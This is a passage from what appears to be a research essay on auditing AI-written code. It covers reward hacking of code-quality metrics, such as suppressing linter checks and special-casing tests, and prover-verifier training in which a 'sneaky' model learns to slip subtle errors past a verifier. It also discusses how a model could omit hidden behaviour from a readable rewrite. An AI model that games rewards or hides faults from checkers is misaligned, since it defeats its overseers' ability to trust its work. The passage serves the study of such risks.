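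Rewarding correctness as well keeps empty programs from getting a high reward, but a program can still pass its tests and exploit the analyzer. Pylint, for example, lets programmers turn off its checks with a comment. Unless the reward blocks such comments, a model can raise its score more easily by adding one than by fixing the code. Splitting a complicated function into arbitrary pieces can also satisfy a complexity limit, just as it can lower the erosion score.

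People do not always accept code changes that pass an analyzer. Kadam cites a study in which reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed the analyzer CodeQL. Kadam also compared best-of-four with a loop that repeatedly gave a model the analyzer's findings to fix. On Gemma 4 31B, the loop left 10.2 issues per thousand lines, compared with 19.2 for best-of-four, but the judge gave its code a lower score (3.94, compared with 4.48). The judge also preferred best-of-four on the other three models that Kadam tested in depth.

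Models can also game the tests. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect special-casing, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. A short special case may pass an analyzer's checks, so adding a readability score wouldn't discourage it.

A language model judge can recognize problems that rules miss, but it has its own biases. Kadam cites evidence that judges prefer longer explanations of code than developers do. As with human ratings, training on a judge's scores could therefore encourage comments that don't help anyone find a fault. Kadam found no study of code that controls for length in such a reward. Rewards based only on an analyzer tend to favor short or empty code, so combining a judge with an analyzer might balance the two biases, but it might also produce code that exploits both.

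### Evidence from outside the reward

One way to detect gaming is to evaluate the code with a measure that wasn't used in training. Few studies in Kadam's review both rewarded quality only when programs passed tests and evaluated the result with a separate measure. Of the 124 training studies, 21% used human evaluation. Among the studies that trained models for readability or maintainability, 16 used a static analyzer as a training signal and only one used human judgements.

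As a separate check, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people 159 pairs of solutions, each with one from the Qwen model trained with the quality score and one from the version trained without it, and asked which was of higher quality. Without knowing which was which, people chose the quality-trained model's code 78.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the reward improved something people notice.

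The gain from training with the quality score may have been fairly superficial. In one pair of examples, both functions add up the numbers at certain positions in a list. The one from the model trained without the score imports a library it never uses and catches an error that cannot occur. The other has no unused import, states its types and is shorter, so it looks tidier. But it begins with an unnecessary check for an empty list, since the rest of the function already returns zero in that case.

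A reader would probably prefer the second version and might check it faster, but the people in the experiment only had to say which version looked better. Robeyns and Aitchison, Yao and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Kadam did not test whether people find more of the faults in a model's code after the model has learned to write cleanly, which is the most important test for audits.

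## Training models to write what a weaker checker can verify

Analyzer scores and ratings can reward code for looking clean, but they don't test whether a reader would find its faults. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward closer to that test. Training on correct answers alone had made their model's mathematics solutions harder to check, so they also trained it against a much smaller model that had to tell right solutions from wrong ones. People found the resulting solutions easier to check, but the model solved fewer problems. A later proposal is to avoid this loss by solving the problem first and then rewriting the solution. For code, that would mean writing a working program and then making it readable.

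### Completeness and soundness

The method, checkability training, is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which judges them. Let $h(x)$ be the helpful prover's solution to problem $x$, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's verdict on a solution $z$, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject. Kirchner and colleagues require two things. Completeness means that for every problem $x$,

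$$h(x) \text{ is correct and } v(x, h(x)) = 1$$

Soundness means that for every problem $x$ and every prover $\pi'$ of the same model class,

$$\pi'(x) \text{ is incorrect} \;\Longrightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

The second condition also covers provers that try to deceive the verifier. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but not complete, and accepting everything fails soundness as soon as a prover makes a mistake. Real models can't meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a prover that is usually correct and accepted, and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

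*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), which introduced this kind of game, proves that the game has bad solutions if the prover commits to a strategy first. Roughly, a prover that is rewarded whenever its answer is accepted, right or wrong, gains nothing by committing to arguments that would expose its errors. If the verifier commits first, the prover has to meet the verifier's standard.

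For this second version, Kirchner and colleagues prove that equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness. If the verifier gave credit to some wrong solution, a deceptive prover would switch to that solution, and the verifier could then do better by rejecting it. The proof assumes that provers can write any solution, so it motivates the training but doesn't guarantee that the training works.

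### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues divided a large set of school mathematics problems with known answers into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover. Each round begins with the verifier. It sees pairs of solutions to the same problem, a correct one $z^+$ and an incorrect one $z^-$, and learns to give the correct one a higher score $V$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(V(x, z^+) - V(x, z^-)\bigr)$$

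plus a small term that keeps the scores near zero. In the first round, all the solutions come from the starting model.

The prover then trains with PPO. One model plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it has to write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it has to slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and still convince the verifier. Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch. The reward is

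$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution fits the helpful role, and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role.

In one training problem, two flatmates paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs 50 dollars, and they share the cost equally. They need 1,150/400 = 2.875 gallons, so they buy three and pay 75 dollars each. A sneaky solution from late in training gave 1,150/400 as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons, and concluded that each pays 100 dollars. The table applies the reward to four possible solutions, with invented scores. In real training each role has its own batch, but the table uses the same four solutions for both to make the roles easier to compare.

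| Solution | Score | $V'$ | Reward as helpful | Reward as sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 75 dollars | 2.0 | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Rambling, 75 dollars | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| One wrong division, 100 dollars | 1.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong, with several obvious errors | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover learns to write the clear solution, and the sneaky prover learns to hide a single wrong division in otherwise sound work. Both provers start the next round from their original weights, but the verifier now also trains on the previous provers' solutions. It learns to mark down errors like the wrong division, so the new sneaky prover has to find a flaw that is harder to see. An early sneaky solution to another problem converted three hours to 150 minutes and then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33.

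Under the original reward, the helpful prover scores lower for a rambling correct solution (−1) than for a convincing wrong one (−0.4). Kirchner and colleagues also tried a gate, which gave a solution its verifier score if it fitted the prover's role and −2 otherwise, but this worked worse. The helpful and sneaky provers developed styles so different that a very small model could tell them apart throughout training, and a verifier can then learn to recognise a style without learning to recognise errors. With the original reward, the same kind of small model could hardly tell the two provers apart by the last round.

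### What readers gained and what it cost

The contractors who had struggled with the correctness-only solutions also judged solutions from the helpful prover, with the same 45-second limit. As the prover went through more rounds of training, they judged its solutions more accurately and reached correct verdicts faster. By the end, the solutions were about as legible as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct.

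In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee report that the model still solved fewer problems after checkability training (60%) than after training for correctness alone (80%). This loss of 20 percentage points is the legibility tax.

The figure is specific to one experiment and may be too pessimistic. The prover had to work out the answer in the same text that it wrote for the reader. Its accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. The prover was still improving from round to round.

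The helpful prover and the sneaky prover are the same network with different instructions. This creates a risk for audits, because a developer who released the helpful one would also be releasing a model that has practised hiding errors. In a pilot study, ten contractors became worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues consider this pilot flawed, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired.

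The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against verifiers from each round and counted the training steps each attacker needed to find an exploit. After the first round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth and last round tested. These attacks test only a few of the provers that a sound verifier must resist.

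Some current models resist simple deception without any such training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of 198. Haiku accepted 18 when Sonnet also knew that its opponent was a smaller model. But Sonnet was only following instructions, and a prover trained against Haiku could learn which arguments work on it.

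### How weak the checker should be

The size of the verifier affected whether checkability training worked at all. Kirchner and colleagues measured size by the computing power used in pre-training.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar, successful training throughout the range |
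| Equal | Accurate provers, poor legibility |

A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check any solution, however clear. Trained with the smallest verifier, the prover answered a question about a father's age with pages of empty phrases and a total of 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover can follow convoluted solutions, so the prover has little reason to simplify them. Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. They tuned their settings mainly for a verifier of one size, though, so better settings might prevent some of these failures.

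If the useful range depends on the gap between prover and verifier, developers need a checker that struggles with the same things as a human reader, so they can't simply use their best model. In school mathematics, a small model happened to be a good substitute for human readers, which Kirchner and colleagues found surprising.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee propose to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers, and then its weights stay fixed. A translator rewrites each solution in a form that a verifier can check, and must end with the same answer as the solver. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

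With this change, completeness requires the verifier to accept a translation if its answer is correct. A wrong answer from the solver no longer counts against the translator. In the theoretical version of the game, a translator that receives a wrong solution should stay faithful to it and still try to convince the verifier, which an auditor would not want. In training, Kim and Lee partly reversed the reward for such cases, so that an especially convincing translation scored lower.

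They tested the idea on school mathematics, using a solver and translator with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion. The joint method in the table is their own version of checkability training.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Joint method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the tax almost disappeared. But a translator could also avoid the tax by copying the solver's text word for word, which would score 57.0%, so the result matters only if the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the two rounds, and give some examples. They saw limited improvement with a smaller verifier of 0.5 billion parameters.

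The joint method lost about 35 percentage points here, far more than in the original experiment. Kim and Lee name two possible causes: the joint prover combined two goals in one model, and it had no chain of thought in which to work before writing its proof. If the second cause explains most of the loss, a single model that reasons before it writes, as many current models do, might avoid the loss too, without needing a translator. An experiment could test this by giving the joint prover a reasoning phase and changing nothing else.

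### The same game with programs

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to write programs that a weaker verifier can check. In the closest work, *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained models to argue about existing programs. They took correct human solutions to contest problems and had a model insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o, as the prover, then exchanged messages with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which had to decide whether each program met its specification.

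After eight rounds of training, the two best forms of conversation improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier that trained alone. Some of this advantage may exist because the lone verifier was trained poorly, as it became much more accurate under a modified training method. The provers never wrote or changed a program, so they could learn to explain tangled code but not to write clearer code.

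Checkability training for code might use a verifier that reads programs but can't run them. The helpful prover would earn a reward for programs that pass a thorough hidden test suite and that the verifier judges correct. The sneaky prover would earn one for programs that fail a hidden test but that the verifier still judges correct. If one hidden test used a parcel of exactly 10 kg, the sneaky prover could do well with the tangled courier function, which fails that test but whose fault is hard to see. If the verifier then learned to give lower scores to code with expressions like `a and w // 10`, the helpful prover would earn more by writing plain comparisons.

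This depends on the tests finding the fault. If no hidden test used exactly 10 kg, the faulty courier functions would count as correct, and the verifier would learn to accept them. A verifier trained on the faults that tests do find might still recognise some that they miss, but nobody has tested this for code.

It is also uncertain whether the benefit would carry over from small models to people. If a name like `b` doesn't make the code harder for the verifier to check, training doesn't reward the prover for choosing a clearer one.

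### Rewriting programs without changing them

The translation approach can be applied to code without new theory. One model writes a program that passes its tests, and another rewrites it for readers. Establishing that the rewrite is faithful is much harder than in mathematics, where a translation only has to end with the same number as the original, because a rewritten program has to behave like the original on every possible input.

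Code has one advantage, because a computer can run the original and the rewrite and compare their results. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, did this for 3,538 rewrites that six models made of short Python programs. They asked the models to make each program either simpler or faster, and to return it unchanged if they could not do so safely. They then ran both versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and counted any difference in results as a change in behaviour.

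Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of rewrites changed the program's behaviour. The rate was roughly 26% both for rewrites meant to simplify the code and for those meant to speed it up. Of the 933 rewrites that behaved differently, 202 (about 22%) passed all the existing tests. The collection with the most tests per problem missed slightly more of the changes than the others, perhaps because many of its tests covered the same parts of the program.

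The six models, which include GPT-4o, are now old. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, found far fewer problems when GPT-5.1 rewrote Java code for readability five times in a row. The share of tests passed fell by less than one percentage point with each rewrite, and 1,070 of 59,489 test runs failed overall. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Dristi and Dwyer counted a program as changed if a single input gave a different result, while Peitek and colleagues counted individual tests. A program that failed one test in fifty would barely affect Peitek and colleagues' total. The Java code also consisted largely of common algorithms, which GPT-5.1 had probably seen in training.

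When behaviour did change, it was typically in an edge case such as empty input, which tests often leave out.

Peitek and colleagues gave the model some versions of the code with meaningless names and others without comments. After a few rewrites, the results closely resembled rewrites of the original code. In spot checks, the new names seemed to suit their context. But unless the prompt asked for comments, the model consistently removed them, including any that might have explained why the code was written as it was. The researchers did not test whether readers found the rewritten code easier to understand.

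Larger rewrites go wrong more often. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 refactoring tasks from real projects. The human developers had changed about 92 files per task on average. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 kept the tests passing in 76% of tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini in 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 often replaced text indiscriminately throughout the project. GPT-5.2 reached the spending limit in 14 tasks, so some of its failures may be unfinished work.

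A model that rewrites code for readers also has to decide what needs changing. When Thillen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 only which area to improve, its score for matching the human refactoring without breaking the tests fell from 69.6% to 7.9%. Refactorings that differed from the human one might have been just as good, but the agents also took shortcuts, such as fixing a misspelled class name and ignoring the wider problem.

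In *SWE-Refactor*, Xu, Yang and Chen (2026) report that a Codex agent succeeded on only 39.4% of refactorings that combined several steps, such as moving a method and renaming it. Success also required a tool to recognise the intended change, so a failure didn't necessarily mean that the program behaved differently. *RefactorAssist* (2026) examined 300 failed tests and traced many of them to misunderstood context or faulty code generation rather than a change in the program's logic. A rewrite that runs and passes the tests but behaves slightly differently is more dangerous than one that doesn't compile, because it can mislead an auditor.

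A developer could keep a rewrite only if it passes the tests and matches the original on many generated inputs, and otherwise fall back on the original. Kadam found that methods that repeatedly fix analyzer findings preserved correctness mainly when they included such a check. However, the fallback would probably be most common for complicated programs, which most need a readable version. In Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, 32% of rewrites of whole contest programs changed the program's behaviour, compared with 22% of rewrites of the simplest set of functions.

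### Auditing one program and running another

Once a readable version exists, the developer has to decide which version to run. Running the readable one is simplest, because the auditor then reads the program that people will use. An error in the rewrite is then no worse than any other bug, and the auditor may find it.

Comparing the two versions can even help the audit. Suppose a model rewrites the tangled courier function and, following the price list, writes `<= 10`. For a parcel of exactly 10 kg, the original charges 20 euros and the rewrite charges 9. Anyone who looks into the difference will find the fault in the original. But the comparison has to include that weight. With 2,000 random weights up to 30 kg in steps of 10 grams, the chance of including exactly 10 kg is about 49%. In steps of 1 gram, it is about 6%. Testing values at and around each boundary would work much better.

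Sometimes the original code has to run, usually because it is faster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how an inspector could check a developer's claims about how it trained a model. It suggests that the developer might submit one version of the code that is easy to validate and another that runs at the original speed, and that the inspector could check that their outputs are similar enough.

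The audit then applies to the running program only as far as the comparison shows that the two versions match. That may be good enough for accidental faults that affect many inputs, but not for deliberate ones. Suppose the original secretly undercharges one customer, as in the earlier example, and the courier has a million customers. A readable version without that rule would match the original's price for every other customer, and a random sample of 2,000 customers would have about a 0.2% chance of including the right one. The auditor would read the version without the rule and approve the original, which still has it, so the rewrite could make the audit worse in this case.

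Comparing outputs also misses side effects. Two functions can return the same price while one of them sends the customer's address to another server. For code that might contain something deliberately hidden, the comparison would have to include files, network traffic and changes to stored data.

Who writes the readable version also matters. A model that had hidden something in the original could leave it out of the translation. A separate model would have less reason to do that, but it might still remove a condition that looked like a mistake. An auditor would want a translation that keeps every oddity and makes it easy to see.

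Some changes carry much less risk. Ordinary programming tools can rename a variable everywhere it appears or format the code consistently, in most code without changing what it does. A model could choose the new names. Renaming would turn `w` into `weight_kg`, but it wouldn't simplify `4 * a + 11 * (b > 0)`. For expressions like that, the auditor could use a full rewrite as a guide to what the code is supposed to do, then check the original against it line by line.

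## Whether proofs and AI reviewers can replace human reading

Training models to write readable code is worthwhile only if people keep reading it. Some programmers argue that people should stop reading code and leave the checking to machines.

### The case for code that nobody reads

Compilers translate source code into machine code, which people rely on even though hardly anyone reads it. Developers could treat source code written by a model the same way, by stating what they want and testing the code without reading it.

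Models may stop writing readable code anyway. Chess and Go programs first imitated human play, but once they trained by playing against themselves, they found moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Training on results could similarly lead models away from human coding habits. People could then test how a large program behaves, as they would with a physical object, but studying its inner workings would take a lot of work and might teach them little.

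Programmers write comments and clear names mainly for whoever changes the code later. If the model that wrote a program is always available to change it, that effort is wasted, and programs can become more complex than any person can follow.

Human review is also a weak standard because reviewers get tired and skip lines, while a machine can apply the same check to every line. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

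The comparison with compilers is imperfect because a compiler follows fixed rules that are tested every day on countless other programs, and people can still read the source code it started from. A model follows no such rules when it turns a request into a program. If nobody reads the program, the only readable description left is the request, such as "9 euros up to and including 10 kg", and the program has to be checked against it some other way. Asking the model to explain its code isn't enough, because a model that misunderstood the request may repeat the misunderstanding in its explanation.

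### A proof about the courier function

Formal verification can make that connection. It uses a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input, and a proof checker, itself a fairly small program, verifies each step. Here is the courier function in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, with weights in whole grams:

```lean
-- Specification: p is the right price for a parcel of g grams
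def MatchesPriceList (g p : Nat) : Prop :=
  (g ≤ 2000 → p = 5) ∧
  (2000 < g ∧ g ≤ 10000 → p = 9) ∧
  (10000 < g → p = 20)

-- Program
def parcelPrice (g : Nat) : Nat :=
  if g ≤ 2000 then 5
  else if g ≤ 10000 then 9
  else 20

-- Theorem and proof
theorem price_is_right (g : Nat) :
    MatchesPriceList g (parcelPrice g) := by
  unfold MatchesPriceList parcelPrice
  split
  · omega
  · split <;> omega
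```

The arrow means "if … then" and `∧` means "and". In the proof, `unfold` inserts the two definitions, `split` separates the proof into cases for the two outcomes of an `if`, and `omega` proves the remaining inequalities by arithmetic.

This program has the corrected comparison. With the original faulty one, `g < 10000`, no proof exists, because the program returns 20 at exactly 10,000 grams and the specification requires 9. None of the four tests used that weight, but the theorem covers every weight.

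A developer could prove the same theorem about a corrected version of the tangled function without anyone having to work out what `b` holds. The proof doesn't have to be readable either. Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A proof can therefore replace reading the program for the properties that someone has stated.

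### How far model-written proofs have come

In 2025, models could rarely write such proofs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best general model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks. It wrote specifications that were neither too loose nor too strict for 52.3%, but found a proof in one attempt for only 4.9%. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that by 2026 the company's own system had solved 100% of the benchmark and a rival, Aristotle, had solved 96.8%.

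Success also depended on the language. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 82% in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in much of the proof.

Verification costs have also fallen. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote and verified, and estimates that this level of assurance became 20 to 40 times cheaper. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost for cryptographic code in Rust at a few dollars per line, but notes that models still try to cheat.

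In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described proofs that Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Each "fuzz test" is a small program that passes its input to part of a library. The project with Theorem turned the expected outcome of such tests into theorems about every input up to a set size.

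EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the guarantee:

| | Inside the proofs | Outside the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Whether results are right, unless an assertion checks them |
| Code | Whatever the 239 fuzz tests run | The rest of each library |
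| Input | Anything under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Machine | A model of one RISC-V processor type running Linux, with one thread and a fixed memory budget | Other processors, several threads, errors in the model |

Some of the proofs came only after Claude had patched bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. It puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody needs to read it if the checker is sound.

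Both faulty courier functions would pass this kind of proof, because they return a price for every weight and never crash. Charging 20 euros for a 10 kg parcel is a logic bug, meaning behaviour that breaks the implicit rules of how the software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). OpenNET reports that the October project went further in at least one case, where Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

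Proofs can cover much richer properties if someone specifies those properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the code library behind the Signal messaging app, also at the level of machine code. Their theorems cover properties such as forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages. AI agents wrote the proofs on their own, but people guided the writing of the specifications.

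### Reading the specification instead

The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. The proof checker can't verify that those 26,000 lines describe what people want, so people have to read them or trust whoever did. They are about 1/250 the length of the proofs, but auditing them is still a substantial task.

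A specification isn't always much shorter than the program. In the VERINA tasks, the median specification had 4 lines and the median program had 9, but the longest specification had 62 lines and the longest program only 38. The courier specification is almost a copy of the program, so a reader who would miss the wrong comparison in the program could also miss it in the specification. Proofs save the most reading when a property is much simpler than the code that achieves it, such as when a complicated sorting method only has to put its result in order.

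Suppose the courier's programmer misreads the price list and writes `g < 10000` in the specification too, so that parcels of 10,000 grams or more cost 20 euros. The faulty program then has a valid proof. It would also satisfy a correct but incomplete specification, such as one requiring only that every price is 5, 9 or 20 euros and that heavier parcels never cost less than lighter ones. People can easily approve mistakes like these. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, they approved about half of the incorrect assertions.

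Experts also disagree about what counts as a correct specification. On CLEVER, a benchmark of Lean tasks, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of problems, but the benchmark's scoring accepted only 81.3%, according to ScienceToStartup. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications in their own collection that trivial programs could satisfy, some because people had left out part of the intended behaviour.

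A verified program can still fail in ways its theorems don't cover. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression library. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for two functions that copied the data without compressing it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had a Claude agent test the library with more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed the part that opens archives, about which nobody had proved anything. It also found a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program needs to run.

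A proof about a design may not cover the code that implements it. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers on the Monad blockchain used a mathematical model of the rules to prove that any accepted transaction could pay its fee. The C++ code later departed from that model, and a transaction that couldn't pay its fee crashed a machine on the test network. The team then proved that the code matched the model.

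Buyers can also misjudge what formal verification covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that uses formal verification. Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a codebase and lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. Reviewers can do this only if they can tell where the verified part ends. Cryspen also began revising its documentation to make such details clearer.

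When an agent writes the proof, someone also has to check that it proved the right theorem. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) explains that Lean's approval shows the proof is correct for the statement Lean receives, but not that the agent kept the intended statement. If people have already approved a fixed version of the statement, a tool can automatically compare the agent's version with it.

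Readable specifications make that approval more reliable. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake in the definitions that people had to trust. The mistake made a theorem weaker than intended, even though Claude had taken no shortcuts in its proofs. The team found most of its problems only after building a tool that presented the material clearly to human readers.

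Specifications help least with behaviour that nobody asked for. A theorem about prices can't rule out the leak of customers' addresses in the earlier example unless someone thought to forbid it. Broad rules such as "this function never uses the network" can prevent much of this behaviour, but a person or an AI reviewer still has to read the code to catch anything less predictable.

### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

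That reader could be another model, which doesn't need a complete specification and never gets tired. But AI reviewers still miss a lot. For example, Anthropic's automated reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Category Labs tried several models on bugs its engineers already knew about. In one early design, the blockchain reserved part of each account's balance for fees, but it checked this reserve only for the account that sent a transaction. Bob's transaction could therefore empty Alice's account, leaving Alice unable to pay the fee for her next one. Claude Opus 4.8 missed this fairly simple flaw in the design document, though it found another that was arguably subtler.

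| Fault | Model | Ordinary review | With a formal specification or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve checked only for the sender | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed | Not reported |
| Change to the reserve takes effect at the wrong time | Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed | Found |
| Same fault | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed | Found |
| Same fault | GPT-5.4 | Found | Not reported |
| Same fault | Claude Opus 4.8 | Found | Not reported |
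| C++ code departs from the proved model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed | Found on the second prompt |

In the last case, the model first produced a false proof sketch. It found the fault only when the engineers asked for a counterexample, an input for which the specification fails. They also saw models spend days trying to prove false statements, then find a counterexample immediately when asked. The trials are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that a precise statement of what code should do helps an AI reviewer, much as the price list helps a person reading the courier function.

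A model might be especially bad at reviewing its own code, or code from a similar model. If it misread "up to and including" while writing, it could misread it again while reviewing. These trials don't test that idea, because the engineers had written the designs and the code. Kadam cites evidence that judges favour their own output, which is consistent with the idea, but a judge could prefer its own program and still find the faults in it. A direct test would plant equally subtle faults in several models' programs and have every model review all of them. If the idea is right, each model should miss more faults in its own programs than the other reviewers do.

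Shared blind spots would also make it harder to know when a review is finished. Category Labs describes a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If one review finds $n_1$ bugs, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ bugs appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two AI reviewers find 20 and 15 bugs, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30 bugs (20 × 15 ÷ 10), and the reviewers have found 25 different ones, so about five should remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the reviews are independent and that all the bugs are about equally easy to find. If the program contained 60 bugs, half of which neither model could detect, the reviews could easily produce the same figures, and 35 bugs would remain. A reviewer with different weaknesses, perhaps a person, would help to reveal the error.

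### Code health and AI refactoring

The case against readable code also assumes that machines don't need it. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 5,000 Python programs from coding contests. The researchers scored each program with CodeHealth, a measure from 1 to 10 that deducts points for features people find hard to follow, such as deep nesting and duplicated code. Half scored at least 9, which counts as healthy.

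Six language models and a coding agent then refactored programs to make them easier to maintain. A rewrite counted as broken if it failed any of the program's tests. The risk of a broken rewrite was 15% to 30% lower for healthy code. For example, if 20% of rewrites of the less healthy programs broke, 14% to 17% of rewrites of the healthy ones would. CodeHealth was also a better guide to breakage than either the number of lines or how hard the code was for the model to predict.

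This is an association, and other causes could contribute. Harder contest problems may lead people to write messier programs that are also easier to break. Messy programs may also need larger changes, which leave more room for mistakes. The programs were only 60 to 120 lines long. The researchers had removed all comments, so the results don't show whether comments help models. Some of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the measure.

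Other studies give less support to the idea that readable code helps models. In experiments by Patel and colleagues, the complexity and length of the starting code did not explain whether a model's next change succeeded. In SlopCodeBench, erosion barely predicted whether agents passed the next checkpoint. Readable code probably helps models with some kinds of change, but developers can't rely on that benefit to keep code readable for people.
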